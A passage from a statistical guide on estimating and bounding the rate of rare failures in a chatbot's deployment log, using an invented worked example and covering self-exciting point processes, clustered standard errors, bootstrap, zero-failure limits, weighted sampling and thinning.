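With n = 2/3, the average cluster has three failures and the long-window ratio is 9. To match the invented log's 1.2 failures a week, the background rate must be 0.4 a week, so one failure in three starts a cluster and earlier failures trigger the other two. Cluster sizes vary widely. By the formula in *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007), 51% of clusters contain a single failure and about 5% contain eleven or more.

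The operator can also use the branching ratio to estimate how much the failure rate would fall if each failure triggered fewer later ones. Halving n from 2/3 to 1/3, perhaps by clearing a bad reply from the context, would halve the rate to 0.6 failures a week. Reducing n to zero would leave the 0.4 failures a week that no earlier failure causes.

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, rearrange the variance formula to estimate the branching ratio as n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance). The weekly counts in the invented log give n ≈ 0.68, close to 2/3, but leaving out week 4 reduces the estimate to zero. The method needs enough windows to measure the variance, and each window must be much longer than the effect of a failure, or the method underestimates n. Ten weeks are far too few. Hardiman and Bouchaud's simulations used 4,500 windows,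 each 20 times as long as the decay time of the effect.

Telling contagion from varying risk would remain difficult even with more data. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) fits several models to financial trading data and finds that those with too smooth a background rate overestimate the branching ratio, because the remaining variation is counted as events triggering one another.

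The branching ratio n can also rise above 1 for a time, for instance while users copy a jailbreak from one another. Laub and colleagues say that a process with n above 1 eventually explodes. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that the expected number of events grows exponentially but stays finite over any finite period, so such an episode can start and end within a log. In his simulations, n was 1.35 during the episode and 0.65 otherwise, with a time average of 0.79. Models that assumed a constant n gave a median estimate of 0.96, which is far from the true value in either period.

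Sornette's method uses the data to distinguish a temporary rise in n from a temporary surge of events from outside. In simulations where the surge came entirely from outside, it falsely reported a rise in n less than 1% of the time. However, he warns that a wrong assumption about how long each event's effect lasts can make an outside surge look like self-excitation. His analysis of the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea found that transmission in hospitals had collapsed before the number of new cases peaked. Failures spread by copied prompts could likewise keep increasing for a while after the copying slows.

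A log may contain both a hidden switching state and self-excitation. *Markov-Modulated Hawkes Processes for Sporadic and Bursty Event Occurrences* (2019) combines the two in a model with seven parameters, which is too many to estimate precisely from twelve failures.

### Failure records from large computers

Some of the best evidence on gaps between system failures comes from supercomputers. Schroeder and Gibson (2006), in *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems*, analysed about 23,000 failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1996 to 2005. The data covered 22 systems with 4,750 machines in total, and included every failure that needed an administrator's attention.

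They examined the gaps for one system in detail. For gaps from 2000 to 2005, a Weibull or gamma distribution fitted best and the exponential fitted poorly. The Weibull shape was 0.7 for failures of a single machine and 0.78 for failures anywhere in the system. At a shape of 0.7, about 21% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the mean and 2.6% are longer than five times the mean. These failures were therefore bursty, though less so than in the example with a shape of 0.5.

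In the early years, from 1996 to 1999, however, more than 30% of the gaps for the whole system were zero because two or more machines had failed at once. None of the standard distributions fitted these gaps well. They would also fit the invented log poorly, since eight of its eleven gaps lie within a single conversation and are tiny compared with the rest.

Schroeder and Gibson extended the analysis in a 2010 journal version and found that the expected wait for the next failure grew substantially with the time since the last one, as a falling hazard implies. C² was as high as 35 for some machines and systems. The random-moment formula would then give an average wait of 18 mean gaps for someone who started watching at an arbitrary time.

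They also found that the number of failures in one month helped predict the number in the next. In one system the correlation was above 0.8, and it persisted when they excluded the unsettled early period. If the gaps were independent of each other, monthly totals made up of many gaps would be nearly unrelated. A slowly changing failure rate is therefore a better explanation than a Weibull renewal model alone, even though the Weibull distribution fits the gaps.

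Several of these findings should apply to language model logs. An operator should expect the exponential distribution to fit poorly, analyse the period after a launch separately, and check whether the failure rate varies with the workload. At Los Alamos the failure rate was twice as high at peak hours as at its lowest point in the night. Schroeder and Gibson also distinguish their hand-made records from automatic error logs, which often list one error several times. A chatbot log is more like an automatic error log, so the operator should merge repeated entries from the same cause before measuring gaps.

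The shape of 0.7 to 0.8 should not carry over to chatbots. Much of it reflects hardware faults, and a failed machine stops working until someone repairs it, while a chatbot that has invented a court case keeps answering. Estimates for computers also vary. Schroeder and Gibson cite four earlier studies that found shapes below 0.5, another that found a flat hazard, and another that found a rising hazard.

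### Unfinished gaps and the number of gaps a fit needs

Every log ends partway through a gap. The gap after conversation D has lasted more than two weeks, but its full length is unknown. Statisticians call such a gap censored. Leaving it out makes failures look too frequent, because long gaps are the most likely to be unfinished when the log stops.

The likelihood measures how well a model explains the data. A finished gap of length t contributes its probability density, h(t) × S(t), while an unfinished gap contributes only S(t), the chance that a gap lasts at least that long. For exponential gaps, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean is the total length of all gaps, finished and unfinished, divided by the number of finished ones.

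The effect is visible when we count failing conversations instead of turns. If the first one came in the middle of week 4 and D in the middle of week 8, the three finished gaps add up to 4 weeks, an average of 1.3 weeks. Adding the unfinished gap of 2.5 weeks to the total raises the estimate to 6.5/3, or about 2.2 weeks.

If the log starts at an arbitrary moment, the stretch before the first failure is only part of a gap. It contributes S(t)/M, according to the formula given by Masuda and Hiraoka. With exponential gaps, a complete gap would contribute the same, so the estimate becomes ten weeks divided by four failing conversations, or 2.5 weeks. With Weibull gaps the two contributions differ, and treating the stretch as a complete gap would bias the fit.

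Hawkes models have a related problem at the end of the log, because a recent failure has had little time to trigger others. Sornette corrects for this by counting only the share of each event's effect that falls inside the record.

The number of gaps needed depends on how precisely the operator wants to know the shape. For a Weibull fit to K finished, independent gaps, the standard error of the logarithm of the shape is about 0.78/√K. If the estimated shape is 0.75, the approximate 95% intervals are:

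| Finished gaps | 95% interval for the shape |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 to 1.22 |
| 30 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.64 to 0.87 |

Thirty gaps are just enough to rule out exponential gaps if the estimated shape is 0.75. The operator needs about 60 for an 80% chance of ruling them out when the true shape is 0.75. A shape of 0.5 is easier to detect, and by the same formula ten gaps might be enough, but the formula is unreliable for so few. The usual fitting method also tends to overestimate the shape in small samples, which hides some of the burstiness.

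These numbers refer to gaps between separate clusters, because several failures in one conversation do not give several independent gaps. The invented log has three finished gaps between failing conversations and one between episodes. An operator with so few gaps can't estimate a shape and should calculate the forecast for several shapes, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 1, to see whether the decision changes.

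## Testing for independence and widening the interval

The chance of a failure next week is 70% if turns are independent and 18% if only episodes are, so the operator needs to know which failures count as separate evidence. Three tests can reveal bunching: counting failures in equal stretches of log, comparing the gaps between failures with an exponential distribution, and shuffling the log. With few failures, none of these tests can show that bunching is absent, so the operator also needs ways to widen the interval.

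### Counts in equal stretches

Even for a Poisson process, the variance-to-mean ratio varies around 1 by chance. If the log is divided into W equal stretches, the ratio multiplied by W − 1 approximately follows a chi-square distribution with W − 1 degrees of freedom. The stretches should have equal exposure, because a week with twice the traffic would have more failures even if turns were independent.

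The weekly failing turns in the invented log have a ratio near 10, which makes the test statistic about 90. Under independence it would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. The chi-square approximation is rough when only 1.2 failures are expected per week, but the exact chance is easy to calculate here. If twelve failing turns fall independently into ten equal weeks, the chance that at least eleven share a week is:

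10 × (12 × 0.1^11 × 0.9 + 0.1^12)

This is about 1 in 900 million, so the turns are clearly not independent.

The weekly counts of the four failing conversations have a ratio of 2.3, and the chi-square approximation gives a 1.3% chance of a ratio at least that high. The exact chance that at least three of four conversations share a week is 10 × (4 × 0.1^3 × 0.9 + 0.1^4), or 3.7%, so the approximation understates the chance by a factor of almost three and makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The earlier Poisson model gave a higher chance, 8%, of a week with three or more failing conversations because it includes logs with more than four failing conversations.

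The 3.7% also depends on where the weeks begin and how long each stretch is. With two-week stretches, the chance that at least three of the four conversations fall in the same one is 14%. An operator who noticed the bunch first and then chose the week around it should use the chance that at least three of four conversations fall within some seven-day window, wherever it starts, which is 9.7%.

### Gaps and reshuffled logs

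A test based on the gaps between failures doesn't require the operator to choose a stretch length. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between the observed share of gaps up to each length and the share predicted by the Poisson model's exponential distribution. Standard tables for this test assume that the mean gap was known in advance, so an operator who estimates it from the same gaps will miss bunching too often. It is better to simulate many sets of exponential gaps, fit the mean to each set, and count how often the difference is at least as large as in the log.

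The service handles about 600 turns an hour. If each conversation lasts less than an hour, eight of the eleven gaps between failing turns are shorter than 600 turns. With a mean gap of 83,000 turns, an exponential gap would be that short only 0.7% of the time, so the test rejects independence. For failing conversations, two of the three finished gaps are shorter than a week. With a mean of 2.5 weeks, at least two of three exponential gaps would be that short about 25% of the time, so these gaps are no evidence of bunching.

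Reshuffling requires the fewest assumptions. The operator assigns the failure labels to turns at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled log has at least as much bunching as the original. A useful measure of bunching is the number of pairs of failing turns that share a conversation. The invented log has 19 such pairs, while only about one in 1,700 shuffled logs would have any.

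The operator can change what the test examines by choosing what to shuffle. Shuffling whole conversations between weeks, with their failures intact, tests whether failing conversations cluster in time, and gives the same 3.7% as before. Shuffling conversations between topics tests whether failing conversations share a topic by coincidence. If the log had 250 equally common topics, at least three of four failing conversations would share a topic in only about one in 16,000 shuffles.

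This is much stronger evidence than the timing, but only if the topic is narrow. Software development made up roughly 40% of the traffic in the study by Sharma and colleagues, so at least three of four random conversations would be about it about 18% of the time. The operator also has to define the topics before reading the failures, because almost any three conversations have something in common.

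### Why passing a test proves little

Suppose failing conversations always came in pairs, both in the same week. Four failing conversations would then be two pairs, which would fall in different weeks 90% of the time. Counts at least this uneven have a 6.4% chance under independence, so a test at the usual 5% level would not reject independence in those cases, and would miss the pairing 90% of the time.

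With two events in ten weeks, the test can never reject independence at the 5% level, because even the most extreme result, both events in the same week, has a 10% chance if the events are independent. The invented log has only two episodes, so we cannot tell from its weekly counts whether they are independent.

The tests' power grows slowly with more data. If the true variance-to-mean ratio is 1.5, the operator needs about 75 stretches, each with several failures, for an 80% chance of detecting the clustering. When the log has too few failures for that and there is a plausible reason for them to bunch, such as a shared topic, the operator should assume clustering even if the tests find none.

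### The design effect and clustered standard errors

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For clusters of m turns with intracluster correlation ρ, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, credits the formula to the survey statistician Kish. It comes from adding up variances and covariances. If each turn's outcome has variance v, the m turns contribute mv, and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different turns contribute ρv each. The total is mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

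For the conversations in the invented log, where the correlation is 0.35, the design effect is about 4.2, the same as the variance multiplier from the beta-binomial model. Dividing the twelve failures by 4.2 gives an effective count of 2.9. A tiny correlation can matter just as much when clusters are large. If clusters were topics with 3,000 turns each, a correlation of 0.003 would give a design effect of 10.

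Clustered standard errors don't require equal cluster sizes or a separate estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests of language models in which questions come in related groups. If s is the score of each question and s̄ the average of all n scores, the formula is:

clustered variance of the average = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

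The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is near zero, leaving the ordinary variance. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

In a log, s is 1 for a failing turn and 0 for any other. Multiplying the formula by n² gives the variance of the total number of failures. Because s̄ is almost zero, each ordered pair of different failing turns in the same cluster adds almost exactly 1 to this variance. With conversations as clusters, A adds 6 × 5 = 30, B adds 6 and C adds 2, so the variance rises from 12 to 50, as in the compound Poisson model. If A, B and C form one cluster of eleven failures, the pairs add 110 and the variance is 122. The standard error of the total is 3.5 failures with independent turns, 7.1 with independent conversations and 11.0 with independent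 episodes.

Miller's figures show that the correction can also be large for real models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM ratio implies a design effect of 3.5 and an intracluster correlation of about 0.28, not far from the invented log's 0.35.

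### When correlation fades along a conversation

The design effect treats all turns in a conversation as equally related. If a failure mainly affects the next few replies, the correlation falls with distance instead. Let r be the lag-one correlation, meaning the correlation between one turn and the next, and suppose that turns two apart have correlation r², turns three apart r³, and so on. In a long series, this multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), which equals (1 + r)/(1 − r). The effective sample size is therefore:

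n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

If the failing turns in each conversation of the invented log were consecutive, eight of the twelve would be followed by another failure, so r would be about 2/3. The design effect would then be 5 instead of 4.2, and the million turns would be equivalent to 200,000 independent ones. The formula is less reliable for conversations of ten turns than for long ones. The operator must also put the turns in conversation order before measuring r, because the raw log mixes in other users' turns.

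### Resampling whole conversations

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data. If the operator drew single turns, the six failures in conversation A would scatter and the bunching would disappear. A block bootstrap draws whole conversations instead:

1. Draw 100,000 conversations at random from the log, putting each back after drawing it.
2. Count the failing turns in the drawn conversations.
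3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the totals.

Each new sample contains each failing conversation once on average, but often misses it or contains it several times. The totals have a variance of 50, which matches the clustered formula. Drawing whole episodes instead gives a variance of 122.

The table compares intervals for the failure rate per million turns. The last column is Garwood's exact interval for the number of clusters, multiplied by the average cluster size.

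| Independent unit | Variance of the total | Effective failures | Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | Bootstrap | Exact interval × average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 12 | 12 | 5.2 to 18.8 | 6 to 19 | 6.2 to 21.0 |
| Conversations | 50 | 2.9 | −1.9 to 25.9 | 1 to 28 | 3.3 to 30.7 |
| Episodes | 122 | 1.2 | −9.6 to 33.6 | 0 to 35 | 1.5 to 43.3 |

The estimate is 12 per million in every row because clustering changes only its precision. The negative limits are impossible, so a symmetric interval is a poor choice here. The bootstrap avoids them, but it can't produce a cluster larger than any in the log, and about 14% of the episode samples contain no failures. The last column is the most sensible of the three for so few clusters, but its intervals are still too narrow because the calculation assumes the average cluster size is known.

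### What the correction changed in a study of chats

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) applied these corrections to 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, which contained 11,639 pairs of user and assistant turns. A language model labelled the turns for signs of manipulation. Schessl then tested whether 66 measures of the text, such as how much its meaning changed from one turn to the next, were associated with the labels.

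The lag-one correlation ranged from 0.057 for measures of change between turns to 0.928 for running totals. By the formula above, the 11,639 pairs were equivalent to about 10,400 independent observations for the measures of change but only 435 for the running totals. Treating all turns as independent gave 81 significant associations. Schessl kept the 47 that remained significant both with the reduced sample size and in a bootstrap of whole conversations, a reduction of 42%.

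Of the associations found in 152 conversations, 25 of the 44 that survived correction (57%) reappeared in a hold-out set of 50 other conversations, compared with 9 of the 30 that failed it (30%). The correction therefore helped identify associations that would last, but because some rejected associations also reappeared, failing the correction doesn't prove an association false.

The 42% figure may be too high, because Schessl's sample-size formula uses only the correlation between successive values of the measure. The precision of an association also depends on whether successive labels are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, treating turns as independent causes little error, so the formula may reject too many associations. The paper's claim that completely random labels would produce about 70% false positives is doubtful for the same reason. The figure may also be too low, because the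 bootstrap treats conversations by the same user as independent and, with only five users, may accept too many associations.

This is a single-author study with few users, and its measures have a value at every turn, unlike a failure that occurs twelve times in a million, so the 42% should not be used as a correction factor for failure counts. The study does show that dependence within real chats can be strong enough to change conclusions. Of about 30 papers that Schessl surveyed, 26 tested turn-level results without correcting for this dependence.

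### The dispute over small samples

Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Miller considers this approximation adequate for tests with many questions and sees no need for a bootstrap unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the approximation fails for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends Bayesian models instead.

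Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each interval contained the true score. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard errors gave correct coverage in small samples. The bootstrap also performed poorly. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model, which estimates the overall score and the variation between clusters together, worked at every size.

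The simulation favours that model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and priors that they used to analyse it. When they generated data from other priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on the central limit theorem, and often did better for small samples. This supports their case for using Bayesian intervals on small tests of ordinary skills, where any score from 0 to 100% is possible.

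Priors matter much more when failures are rare. The prior of Bowyer and colleagues gives equal weight to all average rates from 0 to 1 and sets the expected intracluster correlation at about 0.6. For the invented log's conversations, their model gives a mean rate of about 18 failing turns per million, with a 95% range of about 5 to 43. The mean is 50% higher than the plain estimate of 12 because the uniform prior acts like one extra failing conversation and the high expected correlation makes the average cluster larger than the three failures observed. An operator could justify a prior that favors lower rates and weaker clustering, which would lower the estimate.

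The Bayesian range still describes the uncertainty better than an interval that starts at −1.9, but neither method can make up for having only four clusters. The clustered variance of 50 comes mostly from conversation A and has a standard error of about 37. For the two episodes, the variance of 122 has a standard error of about 121.

*Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) collects rules of thumb that call for about 42 clusters, or as few as 20 if they are equal in size. For a rare failure, only clusters with at least one failure should count toward that minimum, because conversations without failures add almost nothing to the variance estimate. The invented log may therefore fall short even though it contains 100,000 conversations.

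### Choosing the level of clustering

Treating conversations as independent when they share a topic makes the interval too narrow. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, warns that clustering too finely generally produces far too many false findings. The problem gets worse as the sample grows if the number of clusters stays the same. Clustering too coarsely makes real effects harder to detect. If it leaves few clusters, it can also produce false findings, because the standard errors then tend to be too small.

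*Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) describes tests that compare the variance estimated from fine clusters with the variance estimated from coarse ones. For the invented log, this would mean comparing 50 with 122. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (Cai, 2021) presents a test for studies with few clusters at either level and describes it as conservative. Two episodes are too few for such a comparison to be conclusive.

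The operator therefore has to rely mainly on what could have linked the failures. If they came from one user's repeated prompts, the right cluster is the user. If a faulty search tool caused them, the right cluster is the period when the tool was faulty. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and others which found that the need to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned treatments, as well as on whether outcomes are correlated. For example, if an audit samples at most one turn from each conversation, the operator doesn't need to cluster by conversation, although shared topics can still link the failures.

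The right unit also depends on the purpose of the estimate. An operator forecasting next week, when people may be discussing different subjects, should count episodes, because the forecast depends on how often new ones begin. An operator estimating the failure rate on the troublesome topic can count conversations about it if they are close enough to independent. If two units are plausible and the operator can't tell from the log which is right, they should report both intervals and base a cautious decision on the wider one.

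### Zero failures when failures cluster

When failures cluster, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of clusters rather than the rate of failing turns. If the expected number of clusters in a log is c, the chance of seeing no failures is exp(−c), which is 5% when c is about 3. After three weeks without a failure, the operator of the invented log could therefore say with 95% confidence that the expected rate was at most one cluster a week.

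The corresponding limit on failing turns depends on the average cluster size, which an operator can't estimate from a log with no failures. If clusters average one failure each, the limit is the usual 10 per million turns. It rises to 30 with three failures per cluster and 110 with eleven. An operator who reports such a limit should state the assumed cluster size and its source, which might be a similar failure mode.

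Researchers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem, since they often have to rely on long test runs without failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each test fails with probability p and a failure is followed by another with probability f. The chance that n tests all succeed is:

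(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − f)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

When p is small and f is not too close to 1, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about exp(−n(1 − f)p), so the 95% upper limit on p is 3/(n(1 − f)). This is the rule of three multiplied by 1/(1 − f), the average length of a run of failures. With f = 2/3, the average run has three failures and the limit after week 3 is again 30 per million. If f is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p for any number of tests, and successes after the first provide no information.

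Salako and Zhao start from a few beliefs stated by an assessor, rather than an assumed value for f, and find the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the system. In one example, the target is a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the figure used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The assessor gives a 5% chance each to positive and negative correlation between successive results. As successful tests accumulate, confidence that the system meets the target rises, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. The fall comes entirely from the chance of positive correlation, and the chance of negative correlation has almost no effect.

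Confidence falls because even a good system with independent results will eventually fail if its failure probability is above zero. A very long clean run is therefore more likely if results are perfectly correlated, and the pessimistic prior assigns perfect correlation only to systems that miss the target. An assessor who thought good systems could also have perfectly correlated results would not lose all confidence. This is a worst-case result and does not mean that clean tests normally make software look worse.

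Perfect correlation across thousands of unrelated chats is implausible, but something similar can happen. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and checks that miss errors. In a deployment log, the equivalents are a troublesome topic that no user has raised yet and a grader that cannot recognise the failure. Either could keep the count of observed failures at zero for months, and more of the same traffic would not reveal the problem.

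*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also covers the case where the assessor thinks the software may have no faults. Clean tests then no longer destroy confidence, but they can't make it complete. With a 70% prior chance of perfect software and a 5% chance of positive correlation, the worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%. This is little help for chatbots. Salako and Zhao don't expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same reasoning applies to a language model.

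The self-driving example also shows that a few isolated failures can be better evidence than no failures. An isolated failure rules out perfect correlation, so later successes become informative and confidence can eventually approach certainty. Each extra failure requires more testing, and consecutive failures require more than isolated ones.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright on deciding how much more testing software needs after an operator repairs a fault. They found that keeping the earlier failures and successes in the calculation, and assuming that the repair changed nothing, is more conservative than starting the count again from zero.

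## Sampling the log and correcting for grader errors

So far the operator has labelled every turn of the invented log with a grader that makes no mistakes. Real operators often can't afford to label a whole log, and real graders flag some good turns and miss some failures. Suppose the budget covers only 10,000 turns, 1% of the log. The operator then has to choose which turns to label.

### Uniform samples of turns or conversations

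The simplest design gives every turn the same chance of selection. The share of failing turns in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the rate, meaning it is right on average over many samples, though any single sample can be far off. A 1% sample of the invented log misses all twelve failures 89% of the time, and a sample with one failure gives an estimate of 100 per million.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) calculates how many items a platform must sample at random and finds that rarer content is harder to estimate precisely. By the same normal approximation, an operator who wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus half the estimate needs about 15 failures in the sample. At a rate of 12 failures per million turns, the sample would need about 1.3 million turns, which is more than the log contains.

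The operator could instead draw 1,000 whole conversations, which also hold 10,000 turns. The estimate is still unbiased, but 96% of such samples contain no failures, because only four conversations in the log have any. The variance is about 4.2 times as large as when sampling single turns, consistent with the design effect for conversations.

This comparison favours single turns only if each label takes the same effort. To judge a random turn in context, the grader has to read the conversation up to and including that turn, an average of 5.5 turns in a ten-turn conversation. Judging 10,000 random turns therefore requires reading 55,000 turns. With the same amount of reading, the grader could judge 5,500 whole conversations, and the variance would be 28% lower. Grading whole conversations also lets the operator see how large the clusters are.

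### Stratified samples and weights

A stratified sample divides the log into groups, called strata, and samples each one at its own rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this for failures too rare to appear in their uniform samples. Suppose a cheap keyword filter marks 20,000 turns of the invented log as suspicious, including every failing turn in conversations A, B and C but not the one in D. The operator spends most of the budget on the suspicious turns:

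| | Suspicious turns | All other turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the log | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Turns read | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each turn read | 2.5 | 490 |
| Failing turns in the log | 11 | 1 |
| Contribution to the variance | 16.5 | 489 |

The plain share of failures in this sample would be far too high, so the operator weights each turn by the inverse of its chance of selection. If πᵢ is the chance of selecting turn i, and yᵢ is 1 for a failing turn and 0 for any other, the estimate for a log of N turns is:

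estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled turns

A failing turn i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and counts as 1/πᵢ failures when it does, so on average it adds one failure to the estimated total. It adds (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ to the variance of that total, which is 99 per failure when every turn has a 1% chance of being sampled.

Stratified sampling reduces the standard deviation of the estimated total to 22 failures, from 34 under uniform sampling. But 97% of the remaining variance comes from the single failure that the filter missed. That failure is absent from 489 out of 490 samples, and in those the estimate averages 11 per million with a standard deviation of about 4. In the one sample that includes it, it counts as 490 failures and raises the estimate to about 500 per million. An operator who calculated the standard error from a typical sample would not see this risk.

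The stratified sample is also worse than a uniform one at ruling out failures that the filter doesn't recognise. A filter built from past failures may miss new kinds. If none of the 2,000 other turns fail, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 1,470 failures among the 980,000. A uniform sample of 10,000 turns with no failures would give a limit of about 300 for the whole log.

More generally, the operator can give every turn its own chance of selection, perhaps in proportion to a suspicion score, and use the same formula. *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971) shows how this can go wrong. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one, and plans to weigh Sambo, who was of average size three years earlier. The statistician insists on a random choice, so they give Sambo a 99% chance and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. They draw Sambo, and the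 formula estimates the herd's total weight as 100/99 of his. Had they drawn Jumbo, the largest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times his weight.

The estimate is unbiased but absurd for every possible draw. Dividing by the sum of the sampling weights in the draw, instead of by the known number of elephants, gives a sensible estimate of 50 times the drawn elephant's body weight. This works because elephants weigh roughly the same. It helps little with rare failures, where almost every value is 0 and a single 1 with a large sampling weight can still dominate the estimate.

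### Daily measurement at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, February 2026) describes a large-scale weighted sampling system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy, so each item counts in proportion to its views.

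Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the platform's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the least suspicious items some chance. If item j has Cⱼ views and selection probability pⱼ, and Yⱼ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

estimated prevalence = (sum of CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / (sum of Cⱼ/pⱼ)

The views cancel, so each sampled item's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score. A violation with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

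A language model labels each sampled item using its content and an expert-reviewed policy description. Before a measurement goes live, its results must agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the language model on new sets of expert-labelled items. When the risk-score model changes, the team computes the old and new scores side by side to check that the resulting estimates agree.

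In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the Pinterest team can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether the estimates are accurate, because Pinterest keeps the absolute levels confidential.

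A simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, shows what happens when the sample leans more heavily towards suspicious items. Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to a power and drew 10,000 items at a time:

| Power of the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to power 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
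| 2 | not stated | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

At a power of 4, one sampled item in five was a violation, but the interval was wider than without a risk score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, fell to about 1% of the items drawn.

Effective sample size can also understate precision. The stratified sample of the invented log has an effective size of about 2,100 turns, but it estimates the failure rate more precisely than 10,000 turns sampled uniformly. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63% while the effective sample size hardly changed, so they also track the number of violations found.

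With the original scores, only about three in a million simulated violations would score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about cases like conversation D, where the score does not indicate the failure.

### Why a sparse sample looks Poisson

Uniform sampling of turns has another effect, which concerns the bunching of failures. Keeping each event of a stream at random with a fixed probability is called thinning. Suppose the number of failures in a stretch of log has mean M and variance FM, so F is its variance-to-mean ratio, and the sample keeps each failure with probability p:

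- The mean number of failures kept is pM.
- If a stretch has n failures, the number kept is binomial with variance p(1 − p)n. Over all stretches this averages p(1 − p)M.
- The expected number kept, pn, also varies between stretches because n does, which adds p²FM.

Adding the two variances and dividing by pM gives the ratio in the sample:

1 − p + pF = 1 + p(F − 1)

Teich and Saleh (1982), in *Effects of random deletion and additive noise*, derived this result for light detectors, which register only some of the photons that reach them. They concluded that a bunched stream moves towards Poisson under thinning but never quite gets there. For the invented log's ratios of 4.2 with independent conversations and about 10.2 with independent episodes, the effect is:

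| Share of turns kept | Conversations independent | Episodes independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 1.32 | 1.92 |
| 1% | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The bunching disappears in a 1% sample because only about one such sample in 700 would include two or more of conversation A's six failures. An operator would need about 12,000 stretches, each with several sampled failures, to detect a ratio of 1.03 with 80% power.

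Aldridge (2026) proves more generally that if you merge n independent copies of any stream of events with a finite average rate and keep each event with probability 1/n, the result approaches a Poisson process as n grows. A sparse sample from a busy service with many unrelated users roughly meets these conditions, so a Poisson-looking sample is no evidence that the full stream lacks bursts.

In principle, F can be calculated from the sample's ratio, r, as F = 1 + (r − 1)/p. But at p = 1%, dividing by p multiplies any error in r by 100. Even 200 stretches would leave a standard error of about 0.1 in r, and so about 10 in F.

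Sampling whole conversations avoids part of the problem because it keeps or drops all the failures in a conversation together. If conversations are independent, the ratio stays at 4.2. Very large clusters also still show up when individual turns are sampled. For example, a news story that caused hundreds of failures might raise the full-stream ratio to 101, and the ratio in a 1% sample of turns would then still be 2.

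### What the simple interval covers

A service with a hundred times the traffic of the invented log, but the same failure rate and ratio of 4.2, would yield a million turns in a uniform 1% sample over ten weeks. If twelve of those turns fail, Garwood's interval of 6.2 to 21.0 per million works well for the average failure rate over that period. Correcting for the sample's ratio of 1.03 should widen the interval by only about 1.5%.

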